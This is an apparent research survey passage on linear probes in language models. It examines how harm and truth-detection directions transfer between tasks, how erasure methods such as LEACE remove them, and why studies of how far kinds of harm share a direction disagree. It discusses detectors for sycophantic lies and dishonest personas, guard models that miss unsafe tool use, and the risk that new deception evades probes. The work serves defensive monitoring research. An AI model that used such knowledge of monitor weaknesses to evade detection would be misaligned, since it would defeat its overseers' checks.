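A transferred direction can have a high AUROC but a low true-positive rate, even after the threshold is reset. Llorente-Saguer applied a harm direction from the base version of Gemma-3 to the instruction-tuned version. Its AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the instruction-tuned model's own direction. But with the threshold reset to give a 1% false-positive rate on the new model, its true-positive rate was 0.175, compared with 0.751 for the model's own direction. This transfer was between models rather than tasks, but it shows why a transfer matrix for a monitor needs a second version with true-positive rates.

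An AUROC well below 0.5, unlike one near 0.5, means that the probe tends to rank the two classes in reverse order. For example, the probe trained on a model playing a dishonest person has an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Reversing its sign would raise this to about 0.72, so the two tasks share information.

If transfer is high, some linear signal in the first task's data also separates the second task's classes. That signal may be a shortcut that arises only because the tasks share a safe class. A shared safe class can give two unrelated harms a cosine of 0.5, which corresponds to a transfer AUROC of 0.86 if the noise is uncorrelated with equal variance and the classes are 3 standard deviations apart. Testing the probe on a harmless third class would show whether the shared safe class explains the transfer. Training a text-only classifier on the first task and testing it on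 the second similarly checks for shared vocabulary.

Low transfer shows only that the probe trained on the first task fails on the second. Another direction might still work on both.

### Transfer between truth probes

Azizian and colleagues trained their main probes on the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, at the token that ends the model's answer. They used another language model to grade each answer as correct or incorrect. The seven datasets covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematical word problems. Probes transferred well among three factual question datasets (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), but the biology and mathematics probes mostly did not transfer to other datasets.

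In Azizian and colleagues' data, cosine and transfer have a correlation of 0.59, so the cosine accounts for only 35% of the variation in transfer. They call the low cosines between their probes the cause of the drop in performance, but a correlation can't establish that.

Ying and colleagues used five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethical judgements. They also built a set of sycophantic lies by asking Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, then asking each question again with an added biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted a response as a sycophantic lie if the model dropped its original answer and gave the user's. The matching honest example had the same question and biography, but the user favoured the model's original answer.

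Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain, and probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four. The same probes had AUROCs of about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and the dishonest-person set. Azizian and colleagues' reasoning would imply that the model represents sycophantic lies separately from ordinary falsehoods.

Azizian and colleagues label whether the model's own answer is correct, while Ying and colleagues label whether a statement is true or whether the model has abandoned its earlier answer. A model that doesn't know the right answer may give a wrong one without any internal sign of falsehood. A correctness probe might therefore depend on signs of difficulty, such as an unfamiliar name or a long calculation, which could easily differ between trivia and arithmetic. The results on statements and lies do test whether poor transfer implies separate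 representations, but because the labels differ, they don't refute the results on correctness.

Transfer can also change with further training. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. A transfer matrix measured on one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

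### Joint training

For joint training, the researcher pools equal numbers of examples from all tasks and trains one probe on them. Each task should contribute the same proportion of harmful examples, since otherwise the probe can gain accuracy by detecting which task an example comes from. The researcher measures AUROC on each task separately. To test whether the joint probe generalises to a new task, the researcher leaves out one task at a time, trains on the rest and tests on the one left out.

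Ying and colleagues also trained a joint probe on all their domains together. It did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe, even on the sycophantic lies and the dishonest-person set, where transfer had largely failed. A single direction could therefore classify all the domains despite the poor transfer.

Such a direction may just be a sum of unrelated features. In the toy example from the first section, harmful requests raise one coordinate by 3 standard deviations and unsafe tool use raises another. A probe with weights (1, 1, 0) has an AUROC of 0.93 on both tasks, although they have no feature in common. With a separation of 10 standard deviations instead of 3, seven unrelated tasks could have a joint probe with an AUROC above 0.99. Since the individual truth probes were nearly perfect, the joint probe's success is consistent with either a shared feature or a sum of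 unrelated ones. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be superpositions of domain-specific ones.

Performance on the left-out task is more informative. Suppose each task raises a feature of its own by 3 standard deviations and a feature shared by all tasks by 1.5. The shared feature alone would give an AUROC of 0.86 on every task. The best joint probe performs as follows.

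| Number of training tasks | AUROC on the training tasks | AUROC on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

With few training tasks, the probe puts much of its weight on features that are useless for the new task. Adding more tasks shifts the weight towards the common feature. If there were no common feature, the last column would stay at 0.50 regardless of the number of tasks.

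Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of their seven datasets and tested them on the one left out. Performance dropped substantially whichever dataset was left out, which they take as evidence that the directions are specific to each task. The toy example shows that a clear drop can also occur when all the tasks share a useful feature, because six tasks may be too few to isolate it. Ying and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), whose probes lost about 25% accuracy on new data when trained on one dataset but generalised robustly when trained on more than 40.

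A further test by Azizian and colleagues asked whether the other six probes could be combined to replace a task's own probe. They restricted the weight vector to the form

w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₆w₆

and fitted only the six multipliers and a bias. The resulting probe was worse than one trained freely on the task, so they concluded that the task's direction lies outside the span of the others. But six vectors span a very small part of a space with 3,584 dimensions, and sampling noise alone can push a direction out of it. If all seven tasks had exactly the same true direction and a same-task cosine of 0.25, the average of six probes would still have a cosine of only 0.82 with that direction. A useful control would be to rebuild a probe from six others trained on separate samples of the same task.

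Azizian and colleagues also trained one probe on all seven datasets, and it performed only slightly worse than the task-specific probes. Adding the seven separate weight vectors worked about equally well. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered, so this result confirms near-orthogonality. However, adding identical vectors causes no interference, while adding unrelated ones does. If the seven probes' scores were uncorrelated and equally variable, and only one probe were informative about each task, summing them would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.69. The small loss seems to fit partly shared information at least as well as their explanation, although it could also occur if each probe's scores varied little on the other tasks.

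A more complex probe did not solve the problem of unseen tasks. Azizian and colleagues trained a set of 16 small neural networks, with another layer choosing between them for each input. This probe did no better on the left-out task than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

They also tried to control errors on the left-out task by changing the threshold. They used conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from labelled calibration examples, and aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers as correct.

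| Method | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Version for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The last method met the target at the 80th percentile but rejected about three quarters of the correct answers. A cautious threshold can limit false alarms or false assurances on a new task, but it can't fix a probe that no longer ranks the examples well.

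The two papers report similar results but draw different conclusions. In both, probes transfer between some domains but not others, and a joint probe performs nearly as well as the individual ones. Azizian and colleagues conclude that the geometries of truth are "irreconcilable", which seems too strong given how well their joint probe did. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific directions coexist, but they tested their joint probe on domains from its training data. They also warn that new kinds of deception may still evade a broadly trained detector.

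### Erasure and the equal-means theorem

Erasure tests what information remains after a direction is removed. The result depends greatly on whether the researcher removes the mean difference or a trained probe's weight vector. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact reason. It proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same mean hidden state. This holds for any convex loss, including that of logistic regression.

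One half of the proof assumes that the harmful and harmless means are equal. Any linear score then has the same average in both classes. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that class's average score, so replacing every score with the common average, which is a constant guess, cannot increase the loss.

For the other half, consider logistic regression with zero weights and the best bias. The probe assigns every example a probability of n₊/n of being harmful, where n₊ of the n examples are harmful and n₋ are harmless. By the formula given earlier for how examples pull on the weights, each harmful example pulls with strength n₋/n and each harmless one with strength n₊/n in the opposite direction. The total pull is

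(n₊n₋/n)(μ₊ − μ₋).

If the class means differ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the probe's weights is not zero at a constant guess. Moving the weights slightly against this gradient lowers the loss, so a constant guess is not the best linear probe.

The two kinds of removal behave differently in a two-dimensional example. Suppose the harmful and harmless means differ by 30 in the first coordinate and 3 in the second, and the coordinates vary independently within each class with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The best weights are proportional to (1, 10), since the second coordinate is less noisy, and they give an AUROC of 0.999. The mean difference is proportional to (10, 1).

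Removing the mean difference leaves only the direction (1, −10). The class means differ by 30 − 30 = 0 along it, so a retrained probe performs at chance. Removing the weight vector instead leaves the direction (10, −1). The means differ by 300 − 3 = 297 along this direction, with a standard deviation of about 100, so the retrained probe has an AUROC of 0.98. In general, if θ is the angle between the weights and the mean difference, removing the weights leaves a fraction sin θ of the mean difference's length. In this example θ is 79°, so 98% remains.

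The eraser that Belrose and colleagues propose, also called LEACE, uses both vectors. For two classes, it simplifies to

x′ = x − [w·(x − μ)/(w·δ)] δ,

where μ is the overall mean, δ is the mean difference and w = Σ⁻¹δ is the best linear probe, with Σ the covariance of all the examples. The best probe determines how much to subtract, and the subtraction is along the mean difference. The class means of x′ are equal, and no other affine edit that achieves this makes a smaller average squared change to the hidden states. Simply projecting out the mean difference also equalises the means, but it usually changes the states more.

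Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly deletes trained weight vectors, can be very inefficient. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the hidden states of the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common class, while LEACE, another erasure method, removed only 17 dimensions.

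### Two erasure results for harm

Two experiments on harmful requests appear to conflict, but they removed different things. Llorente-Saguer removed the mean-difference direction from the hidden states of four small instruction-tuned models, then trained a new direction on what was left, using the estimator that maximises an approximation to AUROC. The table gives the AUROC before and after removal for two ways of forming the vectors.

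| Model | Max-pooled, raw prompt | Last token, chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.992 → 0.516 | 0.991 → 0.719 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.985 → 0.540 | 0.988 → 0.802 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.989 → 0.657 | 0.999 → 0.813 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.983 → 0.680 | 0.994 → 0.788 |

The averages after removal are 0.598 for Llama and 0.780 for Gemma. The Gemma average is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 0.601 for Llama and 0.729 for Gemma under what appears to be the same procedure.

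In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each of 55 categories of harm on the outputs of the attention layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with test accuracy averaging 0.90. They then projected the trained probe's own weight vector out of the hidden states instead, and trained a new probe for the same category. The new probes' accuracy remained high across layers and categories, both in this model and in Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

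The equal-means theorem largely reconciles the two results. Llorente-Saguer's procedure equalised the class means on the training data, so no linear probe fitted to that data with a convex loss can do better than a constant prediction. Shah and colleagues' procedure left the means different unless a weight vector was parallel to the mean difference, so a new linear probe could still distinguish the classes. The experiments also differed in model, data, token choice and measure of performance. Removing each vector separately from the same hidden states would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of vector.

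Neither result shows much about how many directions represent harm. A large drop was likely however widely the signal was spread, because two classes have only one mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, both coordinates separate the classes well, yet removing a single vector defeats every linear probe. The drop is therefore weak evidence for Llorente-Saguer's conclusion that the harm signal is concentrated along one direction for each way of forming the vectors.

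Shah and colleagues suggest that their high accuracies may point to a nonlinear representation of each category, but their retrained probes were linear, so the result shows only that another linear direction worked. The accuracies also call for caution because each category had just ten harmful prompts, compared with ten safe ones. An 80-10-10 split by prompt would leave one harmful prompt for testing, while a split by token could put parts of the same prompt in both the training and test sets.

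One limit of the erasure guarantee helps to explain why Llorente-Saguer's retrained directions still did better than chance. As He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, the means are equal only on the data used to fit the eraser. Llorente-Saguer fitted the eraser on 200 prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca but also tested on three other benchmarks.

Equal means also do not force every linear score to have an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose every harmless prompt scores 1, while 90% of harmful prompts score 0 and 10% score 10. Both means are 1, but a harmful prompt scores below a harmless one 90% of the time, so reversing the sign gives an AUROC of 0.9. Logistic regression trained to its optimum on the erased data would output a constant and have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on that data. An estimator that directly optimizes AUROC can find these remaining ranking differences, so the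 AUROC of 0.780 is not good evidence for a second harm feature.

### Erasing one task to test another

To test for shared information, the researcher erases task A's mean difference from both tasks' hidden states, retrains a probe on task B and measures its AUROC on held-out examples. The researcher must also check that a retrained probe for task A performs near chance on held-out data, and that removing a random direction does not change task B's AUROC.

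For normally distributed classes with the same covariance, we can calculate what to expect. LEACE reduces task B's separation from D_B to

D_B √(1 − c²),

where c is the covariance-weighted cosine between the two tasks' best probes, using the within-class covariance. The next table compares this with transfer for a separation of 3.

| Weighted cosine | AUROC of probe A on task B | AUROC of retrained probe B after erasing A |
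|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Transfer is sensitive to modest overlap between two tasks, while erasure has a large effect only when the tasks are nearly identical. If task B can still be decoded after task A is erased, task B has some information of its own, but it may still share a good deal with task A.

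Detection can survive the erasure of one direction even when both directions detect the same label. Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token harm direction from the max-pooled vectors of the same prompts and refitted. AUROC changed by at most 0.020, and the max-pooled mean difference kept 89% to 98% of its length. The angle already made this likely, since removing a direction at 73° from a vector leaves 96% of the vector's length. So when two mean differences are nearly orthogonal, this kind of erasure adds little information beyond the angle.

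A third task makes the test more informative because it shows how erasing one domain affects transfer between the others. Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time, then retrained probes on all the domains and recomputed the transfer matrix. Probes trained on the remaining domains were still perfect on their own data, and all probes fell to about chance on the erased domain, as the theorem predicts. Between domains that had not been erased, some probes still transferred well, while others failed completely.

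If a probe transfers from fiction to logic before definitions are erased but not afterwards, its earlier success probably depended on something that definitions share with both. Ying and colleagues conclude that some directions are common to a few domains but not all. Training a joint probe on fiction and logic after the erasure would also help, because retraining may have produced a less general direction even though a more general one remained.

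They also used repeated deletion to look for general and specific directions. They removed five directions trained on all domains, then three trained on the four domains other than ethics and lying, then six trained on definitions, facts and fiction. Finally, they trained four directions on each domain separately. These had high accuracy on their own domain and were near chance on the others, so each direction detected something specific to its domain or dataset.

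The five general directions don't show that the model represents truth in five separate ways. The first had accuracies from 0.85 on logic to 1.00 on insider trading, but accurate perpendicular probes can still detect the same feature. In the earlier example with two channels, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, the weights (1, −1) recover the signal s. If the mean of s differs by 3 between the classes and s has a standard deviation of 1 within each, this probe has an AUROC of 0.98. Removing its direction leaves only (1, 1), which gives the score s + 2d. This second probe also detects s, with an AUROC of 0.93 if the distractor d has a standard deviation of 0.5.

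Erasing a joint direction can also leave information that a probe for a single task can use. In the toy example with separate features, the mean differences for harmful requests and unsafe tool use are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the pooled mean difference is (1.5, 1.5). Removing the pooled direction reduces a joint probe to chance, but a probe retrained on either task alone still has an AUROC of 0.93. He et al. found a related effect in four image models, using 85 pairs of face attributes. In all four models, after LEACE had erased one attribute across all the images, a classifier could still detect it among images with the same value of the other attribute. Researchers who erase harm from a pooled dataset should therefore retrain and test probes within each task as well as on the pool.

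## How far kinds of harm share a direction in published comparisons

Published comparisons of different kinds of harm have produced cosines from about 0 to about 0.95. The studies used different models, but they also differed in their safe examples, estimators and text sources, which can move a cosine across much of that range. Jiao and Anderson compared two risks in agent records and found almost no overlap. Shah and colleagues compared probes for 55 categories of harmful question and found that they point in almost the same direction. Maruyama and Pace followed seven categories of harm through the training of Olmo 3 7B and found intermediate overlap. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* covers moral concepts rather than harms, but its controls help to interpret the other three studies.

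| Comparison | Model | Examples | Safe class | Direction | Cosine | Controls on the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and Anderson, 2 risks | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B | 180 and 258 pairs | A matched partner for each example | Mean difference | Near 0 in most layers | Same-task cosine, edit to an unused tool |
| Shah and colleagues, 55 harms | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10 prompts per harm | The same 10 prompts for all | Probe weights | About 0.95, inferred from the rank | None for the safe prompts |
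| Maruyama and Pace, 7 harms | Olmo 3 7B | 1,000 prompts per harm | The same Alpaca prompts for all | Mean difference | Four harms close together, privacy furthest away | Untrained model |
| *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, 6 moral foundations | OLMo-2 1B | 32 pairs per foundation | A matched partner for each example | Probe weights | 0.26 on average | Unrelated concepts, untrained model |

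### Matched pairs for two risks

Jiao and Anderson built pairs of agent records that differ, as far as possible, in only one kind of risk. For unsafe tool use, they drew on TraceSafe, a benchmark that makes safe records unsafe through twelve kinds of edit. Four of these change only a tool's schema, the text that describes the tool and its inputs to the agent. They used the two that only delete information, with 90 pairs of each. In one pair, an agent passes a user's password to a Twitter login tool. The safe schema names the inputs "username" and "password" and describes both, while the unsafe one names them "u" and "p" without descriptions, so the schema no longer identifies which input takes the password. The messages, the other 31 schemas and the login call are identical.

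For harmful content, Jiao and Anderson used HAICOSYSTEM, a collection of simulated sessions between agents, users and tools, in which an evaluator scores each session from 0 (no risk) to −10 on five kinds of risk. They paired sessions that had the same scenario, tools and user, but where one scored below zero on content safety and the other scored zero on all five risks. In one pair, a user asks how to modify a commercial drone for aggressive use. The agent declines in one session and lists ways to arm the drone in the other. Because the two sessions in a pair cannot have identical text, Jiao and Anderson chose the pair that shared the most words when a scenario allowed several. The 258 pairs have a median word overlap of 0.59 and a median length ratio of 1.01.

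The direction at each layer was the mean difference between the last-token states of the unsafe and safe records, with both datasets on a common scale. Rank accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the unsafe record scores higher, so chance is 0.5. For unsafe tool use, it reached 0.98 in general-purpose models and 0.94 in guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It was lower for harmful content, with a peak of 0.73 in Qwen3-4B.

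The guard models' verdicts did not reflect the tool-use signal. The rank accuracy of their output scores was at or below chance on the tool-use pairs, but above 0.7 on harmful content. In all three guards, the direction that favours an "unsafe" verdict over a "safe" one was clearly aligned with the harmful-content direction, but its alignment with the tool-use direction was close to that of random vectors. Jiao and Anderson describe this geometry but do not claim that it caused the errors.

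The cosine between the two risk directions is near 0 through most layers of both general-purpose models. Jiao and Anderson averaged the same-task cosines over five random splits. These are much higher, peaking at 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, around 50 times the typical size for random vectors.

They also applied each direction to the other risk's pairs without refitting it, using the layer where it ranked its own pairs best. In all three guard models, the directions ranked the other risk's pairs less accurately than their own. The cosines come from general-purpose models and the transfer results from guard models, so the two findings support each other only if the geometry is similar in both kinds of model.

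Jiao and Anderson also analyzed a single probe trained on six benchmarks of agent records, with labels that did not distinguish unsafe tool use from harmful content. They broke down the score difference within a pair by coordinate, multiplying the probe's weight by the difference between the two hidden states. Half of the total difference for unsafe tool use came from 23 of 2,560 coordinates, and half of the total for harmful content came from 16. The 23 tool-use coordinates contributed 10.9% of the harmful-content difference, and the 16 harmful-content coordinates contributed 0.7% of the tool-use difference. They take this as a sign that the probe uses largely separate coordinates for the two risks. However, the 23 coordinates make up 0.9% of all coordinates, so 10.9% is about twelve times what they would contribute if every coordinate contributed equally.

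### Which explanations the controls exclude

Noise is the easiest of the four explanations for a near-zero cosine to dismiss. By the earlier formula for larger samples, a cosine of 0.81 between directions from two halves of the data corresponds to about 0.90 between directions from full samples. If the directions for both risks are that stable, noise would lower a true cosine of 0.5 only to about 0.45. The argument is weaker at layers where the directions are less stable, since 0.81 and 0.87 are peak values.

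Jiao and Anderson used mean differences, so it is also less of a concern that training found different but equally good directions. A trained probe can rely on one of several redundant features, but a mean difference includes every feature whose average changes. If both risks strongly raised a common feature, both directions would contain it. A feature whose average changes only slightly could still be useful to both detectors if it also varies little, without affecting the cosine much. The covariance-weighted cosine would reveal this.

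The control edit mentioned in the first section only partly rules out shortcuts. Jiao and Anderson applied it to an unused tool with a similar schema length and position in the list. At the best layer of Qwen3-4B, the unsafe record scored above the safe one in 98.1% of pairs and above the record with the unused-tool edit in 95.6%. That record scored above the safe one in only 54.4%. The score therefore depends on whether the edited tool is the one the agent uses. But the direction may track a badly described tool rather than danger. Deleting the descriptions of a weather tool's inputs would help separate the two, since little harm could follow.

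The harmful-content direction may also rely on a shortcut. In the drone example, the safe agent refuses and the unsafe one complies. If this is typical of the 258 pairs, the direction partly represents refusal, which would be enough to separate it from a tool-use direction based on records with identical messages.

The two kinds of pair also come from different benchmarks. Records in a pair differ by a few words of tool description in one benchmark and by the agent's own answers in the other. The low cosine could reflect this difference as well as the difference between the risks. Constant differences in format between the benchmarks cancel, because each mean difference compares records within one benchmark.

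### The test within one benchmark

Jiao and Anderson addressed this concern with ATBench, which contains both risks in one format. They used 250 records of unsafe tool use, 69 of harmful content and a shared pool of 503 safe records, and split each group into training and test halves. Because a shared safe pool could make any two risks look alike, they removed the direction that separates all unsafe training records from the safe ones. They then trained a probe for each risk. Over ten random splits, the probes averaged AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own risk and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other.

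The low transfer looks like strong evidence for separate directions, but the removal step would produce it anyway. Let t and h be the mean differences of the two risks from the safe pool, with n_T and n_H training records. If the removed direction is a mean difference, like the paper's other risk directions, it is proportional to

n_T t + n_H h.

Projecting this vector out leaves t′ and h′, the remaining parts of t and h. The combination n_T t′ + n_H h′ must now be zero, so

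h′ = −(n_T/n_H) t′.

The two mean differences that remain after the removal point in exactly opposite directions on the training half, however similar they were before. For example, mean differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. If the groups are equal in size, the procedure removes the direction (1, 0) and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. An AUROC below 0.5 on the other risk is therefore not evidence that the two risks were unrelated, because the procedure removed the part they shared, which is what a test for shared information should measure.

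The AUROCs on each probe's own risk are more informative. If the two groups were random samples of the same unsafe records, only noise would remain after the removal, and these AUROCs would be near 0.5 on the test half. They are 0.75 to 0.78, so the groups do differ within one benchmark. They may differ in the kind of risk or only in where the dangerous text appears, since the tool-use group consists of records in which the evidence arrives through a tool.

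### Effective rank and the 55 categories

The 55 probes from the erasure experiment cover categories such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, and all use the same ten Alpaca prompts as their safe class. Shah and colleagues computed an effective rank to measure how many directions the 55 weight vectors effectively span.

If we stack k weight vectors as the rows of a matrix, its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … describe how the vectors spread over perpendicular directions. The squares of the singular values add up to the total squared length of the vectors, and σ₁² is the largest part of this total that lies along any single direction. The effective rank at energy τ is the smallest m for which

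(σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) ≥ τ.

Two unit vectors with a positive cosine of c have squared singular values of 1 + c and 1 − c, so the first singular direction holds (1 + c)/2 of the total energy. The effective rank at 95% energy is 2 when the vectors are perpendicular and drops to 1 once their cosine reaches 0.9, an angle of 26°.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 55 weight vectors have an effective rank of 1 at 95% energy in every layer except the second-to-last. We can convert this to a typical cosine with a formula that *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* verifies on its own probes. If k unit vectors all have a cosine of c with one another, the first direction holds a share of

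[1 + (k − 1)c] / k.

For 55 vectors and a share of 0.95, c is about 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of 18°. This assumes the vectors have equal length, since longer ones affect the singular values more. Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2-7B-Instruct, but at lower energies.

Many of the probes also appear to be near-copies, judging by the words that trigger them. Shah and colleagues listed the ten highest-scoring words for several probes, and the lists for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 share nine words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". The small differences between probes do not correspond to the kinds of harm. When Shah and colleagues clustered the weight vectors and compared the clusters with the dataset's broader harm groups, the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, averaged 0.0003 over the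 layers and never exceeded 0.072.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports five dimensions for its six moral directions, which is compatible with an effective rank of 1. The paper subtracts the average direction before counting dimensions, which removes whatever the directions share and leaves at most five dimensions for six vectors. For 55 vectors with a cosine of 0.95 between every pair, the same subtraction would raise the effective rank at 95% energy from 1 to 52.

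### How much the shared safe prompts could explain

Shah and colleagues ran no control for their safe prompts, so the effect of those prompts can only be inferred. As an earlier section showed, directions from one safe class to unrelated, equally distant classes have a pairwise cosine of 0.5. With 55 such directions, the first component would hold 51% of the total.

For comparison, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* describes probes for six largely unrelated concepts: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. When each example had its own matched neutral sentence, the average cosine between the probes was 0.013, with an interval of 0.005 to 0.020. When non-moral examples of six kinds shared one set of 40 neutral statements, it was 0.53, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.55. The probes reached perfect accuracy in both cases. By the formula above, 55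 probes with a cosine of 0.53 would have 54% of their energy in the first direction.

The shared safe class could therefore explain a cosine of about 0.5, but not 0.95 on its own. For mean differences, a cosine of 0.95 would require the harm categories to be only about a third as far from one another as they are from the safe prompts. All 55 categories must have something in common that the safe prompts lack. This may be harmfulness, or it may be the difference in style between a dataset of harmful questions and one of general instructions. With only ten safe prompts, it could also be a peculiarity of those ten.

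The small sample alone is unlikely to produce such a high cosine. If only sampling error separated the classes, the mean differences would have a cosine of about 0.5, because they share the error in the safe mean. Trained probes could have a higher cosine, because every probe uses the same ten safe prompts and all 55 could do well by memorising those prompts' tokens. The probes' performance on new data is consistent with this. When Shah and colleagues used the highest of the 55 scores to separate new harmful prompts from school mathematics problems, average accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.90 in the original tests.

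The retrained probes from the erasure experiment are consistent with the same explanation. After Shah and colleagues removed each probe's own weight vector, the new weight vectors still lay mostly along one common direction, which held at least 84% of their energy in every layer. Removing a weight vector usually leaves most of the mean difference intact, so the new probes could pick up the same contrast between two collections of text. A direct control would be to train probes on 55 harmless topics in the style of the harmful questions, with the same ten safe prompts. If these probes also had an effective rank of 1, the result would not be specific to harm.

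### Seven categories during training

Maruyama and Pace used 1,000 prompts per category, so their results had much less sampling noise. They released their code and directions and published their results as an exploratory post, which the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against text written with language models. Their directions are the Olmo mean differences whose AUROCs were discussed earlier. They computed them from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts, at 39 points in training, using layer 15 because it gave the best AUROC for harm in general in the final model.

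Maruyama and Pace present the cosines as plots. Directions for drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence form a fairly tight group throughout training. Hate speech and discrimination are further away, and privacy is furthest. They conclude that the categories have a common component but do not reduce to a single direction. Privacy and hate speech move somewhat closer to general harm when developers first train the model to follow instructions, but the order stays mostly the same.

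All seven directions start from the same safe mean, so they would share part of their common component even if the categories were unrelated. The comparison with general harm is also biased because the general direction is an average that includes the category being compared. If seven directions have equal lengths and a mutual cosine of c, each has a cosine of √[(1 + 6c)/7] with their average. This is 0.38 for perpendicular directions and 0.76 when c is 0.5.

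The same broad grouping is visible before training, when the model's weights are random. Maruyama and Pace attribute this at least partly to vocabulary or sentence structure, since an untrained model has not learned that fraud and theft are related. Training does change the geometry, most of all between initialisation and step 100,000, but the early result shows that a plausible grouping of harms can come from the prompts alone.

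A test with random labels suggests that the difference between the datasets largely determines the direction. Maruyama and Pace assigned the "safe" and "unsafe" labels at random 20 times and tested each resulting direction on the true labels. The average AUROC was 0.51, but at later checkpoints individual runs were often far from chance. A slight imbalance in the random labels was apparently enough to align the direction with the difference between BeaverTails and Alpaca, or with its opposite.

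Matched pairs remove much of this effect. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports an average probe accuracy of 0.51 and an average cosine of 0.06 between moral foundations for an untrained OLMo-2 1B. By step 5,000, accuracy had risen to 0.97 and the cosine to 0.34. The cosine then fell slowly to 0.29 at step 36,000. These cosines are probably better evidence of something the model learned than a grouping that exists before training.

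### Relations between moral concepts

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* argues that probe weights show how concepts relate, not just whether a model encodes them. It compares probes for six moral foundations (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity), using moral sentences that are each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. In the middle and late layers, the average cosine between the foundations' probes ranges from 0.23 to 0.27. The average cosine is 0.22 higher than for the matched non-moral concepts (interval 0.20 to 0.24), so the overlap is not a general effect of the method. It may still reflect emotional charge rather than morality, which the paper acknowledges it does not control for.

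The true overlap between the foundations is probably larger than 0.26, because 32 pairs give noisy weights. The paper measures stability by drawing bootstrap samples from the 32 pairs, retraining the probe and computing its cosine with the original. It treats values above 0.8 as stable, and most of those in the middle and late layers are between 0.80 and 0.85. But a bootstrap sample reuses the original examples and so inherits their errors. For a mean difference, a bootstrap cosine of r corresponds to a same-task cosine of about

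ρ = 2 − 1/r².

Pure noise would give r = 0.71, and r = 0.82 corresponds to ρ = 0.51. If this roughly holds for trained probes, correcting for noise would raise the average cosine between foundations from 0.26 to about 0.5.

The evidence for finer relations is mixed. The paper highlights that care and sanctity repeatedly cluster together. In the three layers for which it prints every cosine, however, care is closest to loyalty or fairness, and sanctity is closest to authority. The highest cosines, up to 0.42, are between liberty, loyalty and authority. These may reflect shared subject matter, since sentences about liberty and authority often both concern power.

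The paper's 15 probes for moral dilemmas give better evidence that weights contain some information about which concepts a text involves. Each probe covers one pair of moral foundations in conflict, as when a nurse breaks hospital rules to relieve a patient's pain. At the layer with the largest effect, pairs of probes that shared a foundation had an average cosine of 0.27, compared with 0.20 for pairs that didn't. A permutation test gave p = 0.0001, and the difference, though small, was positive at every layer.

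The dilemmas also show that the plain cosine predicts transfer poorly. On average, only 12% of a dilemma probe's squared length lies in the plane spanned by its two foundations' probes, even at the layer where this share is highest. Yet the foundation probes scored the dilemma higher than its neutral partner in more than 95% of pairs.

### Why the results disagree

The safe class probably accounts for most of the gap between cosines near 0 and 0.95. In the experiment with unrelated concepts, a shared neutral set raised the average cosine from 0.01 to 0.53, a larger change than the 0.22 difference between moral and non-moral concepts. Using matched partners, as Jiao and Anderson did, removes this common component. Wang and colleagues found a cosine of 0.24 between probes for textual and physical danger, but those probes also shared a safe class, so the result is not directly comparable with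 either extreme.

The measured overlap also depends on the estimator. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports that the average cosine between moral foundations at the first layer of OLMo-2 1B is 0.22 for probe weights and 0.41 for mean differences. This cannot explain why Jiao and Anderson found less overlap than Shah and colleagues, because Jiao and Anderson used mean differences, which gave the higher value.

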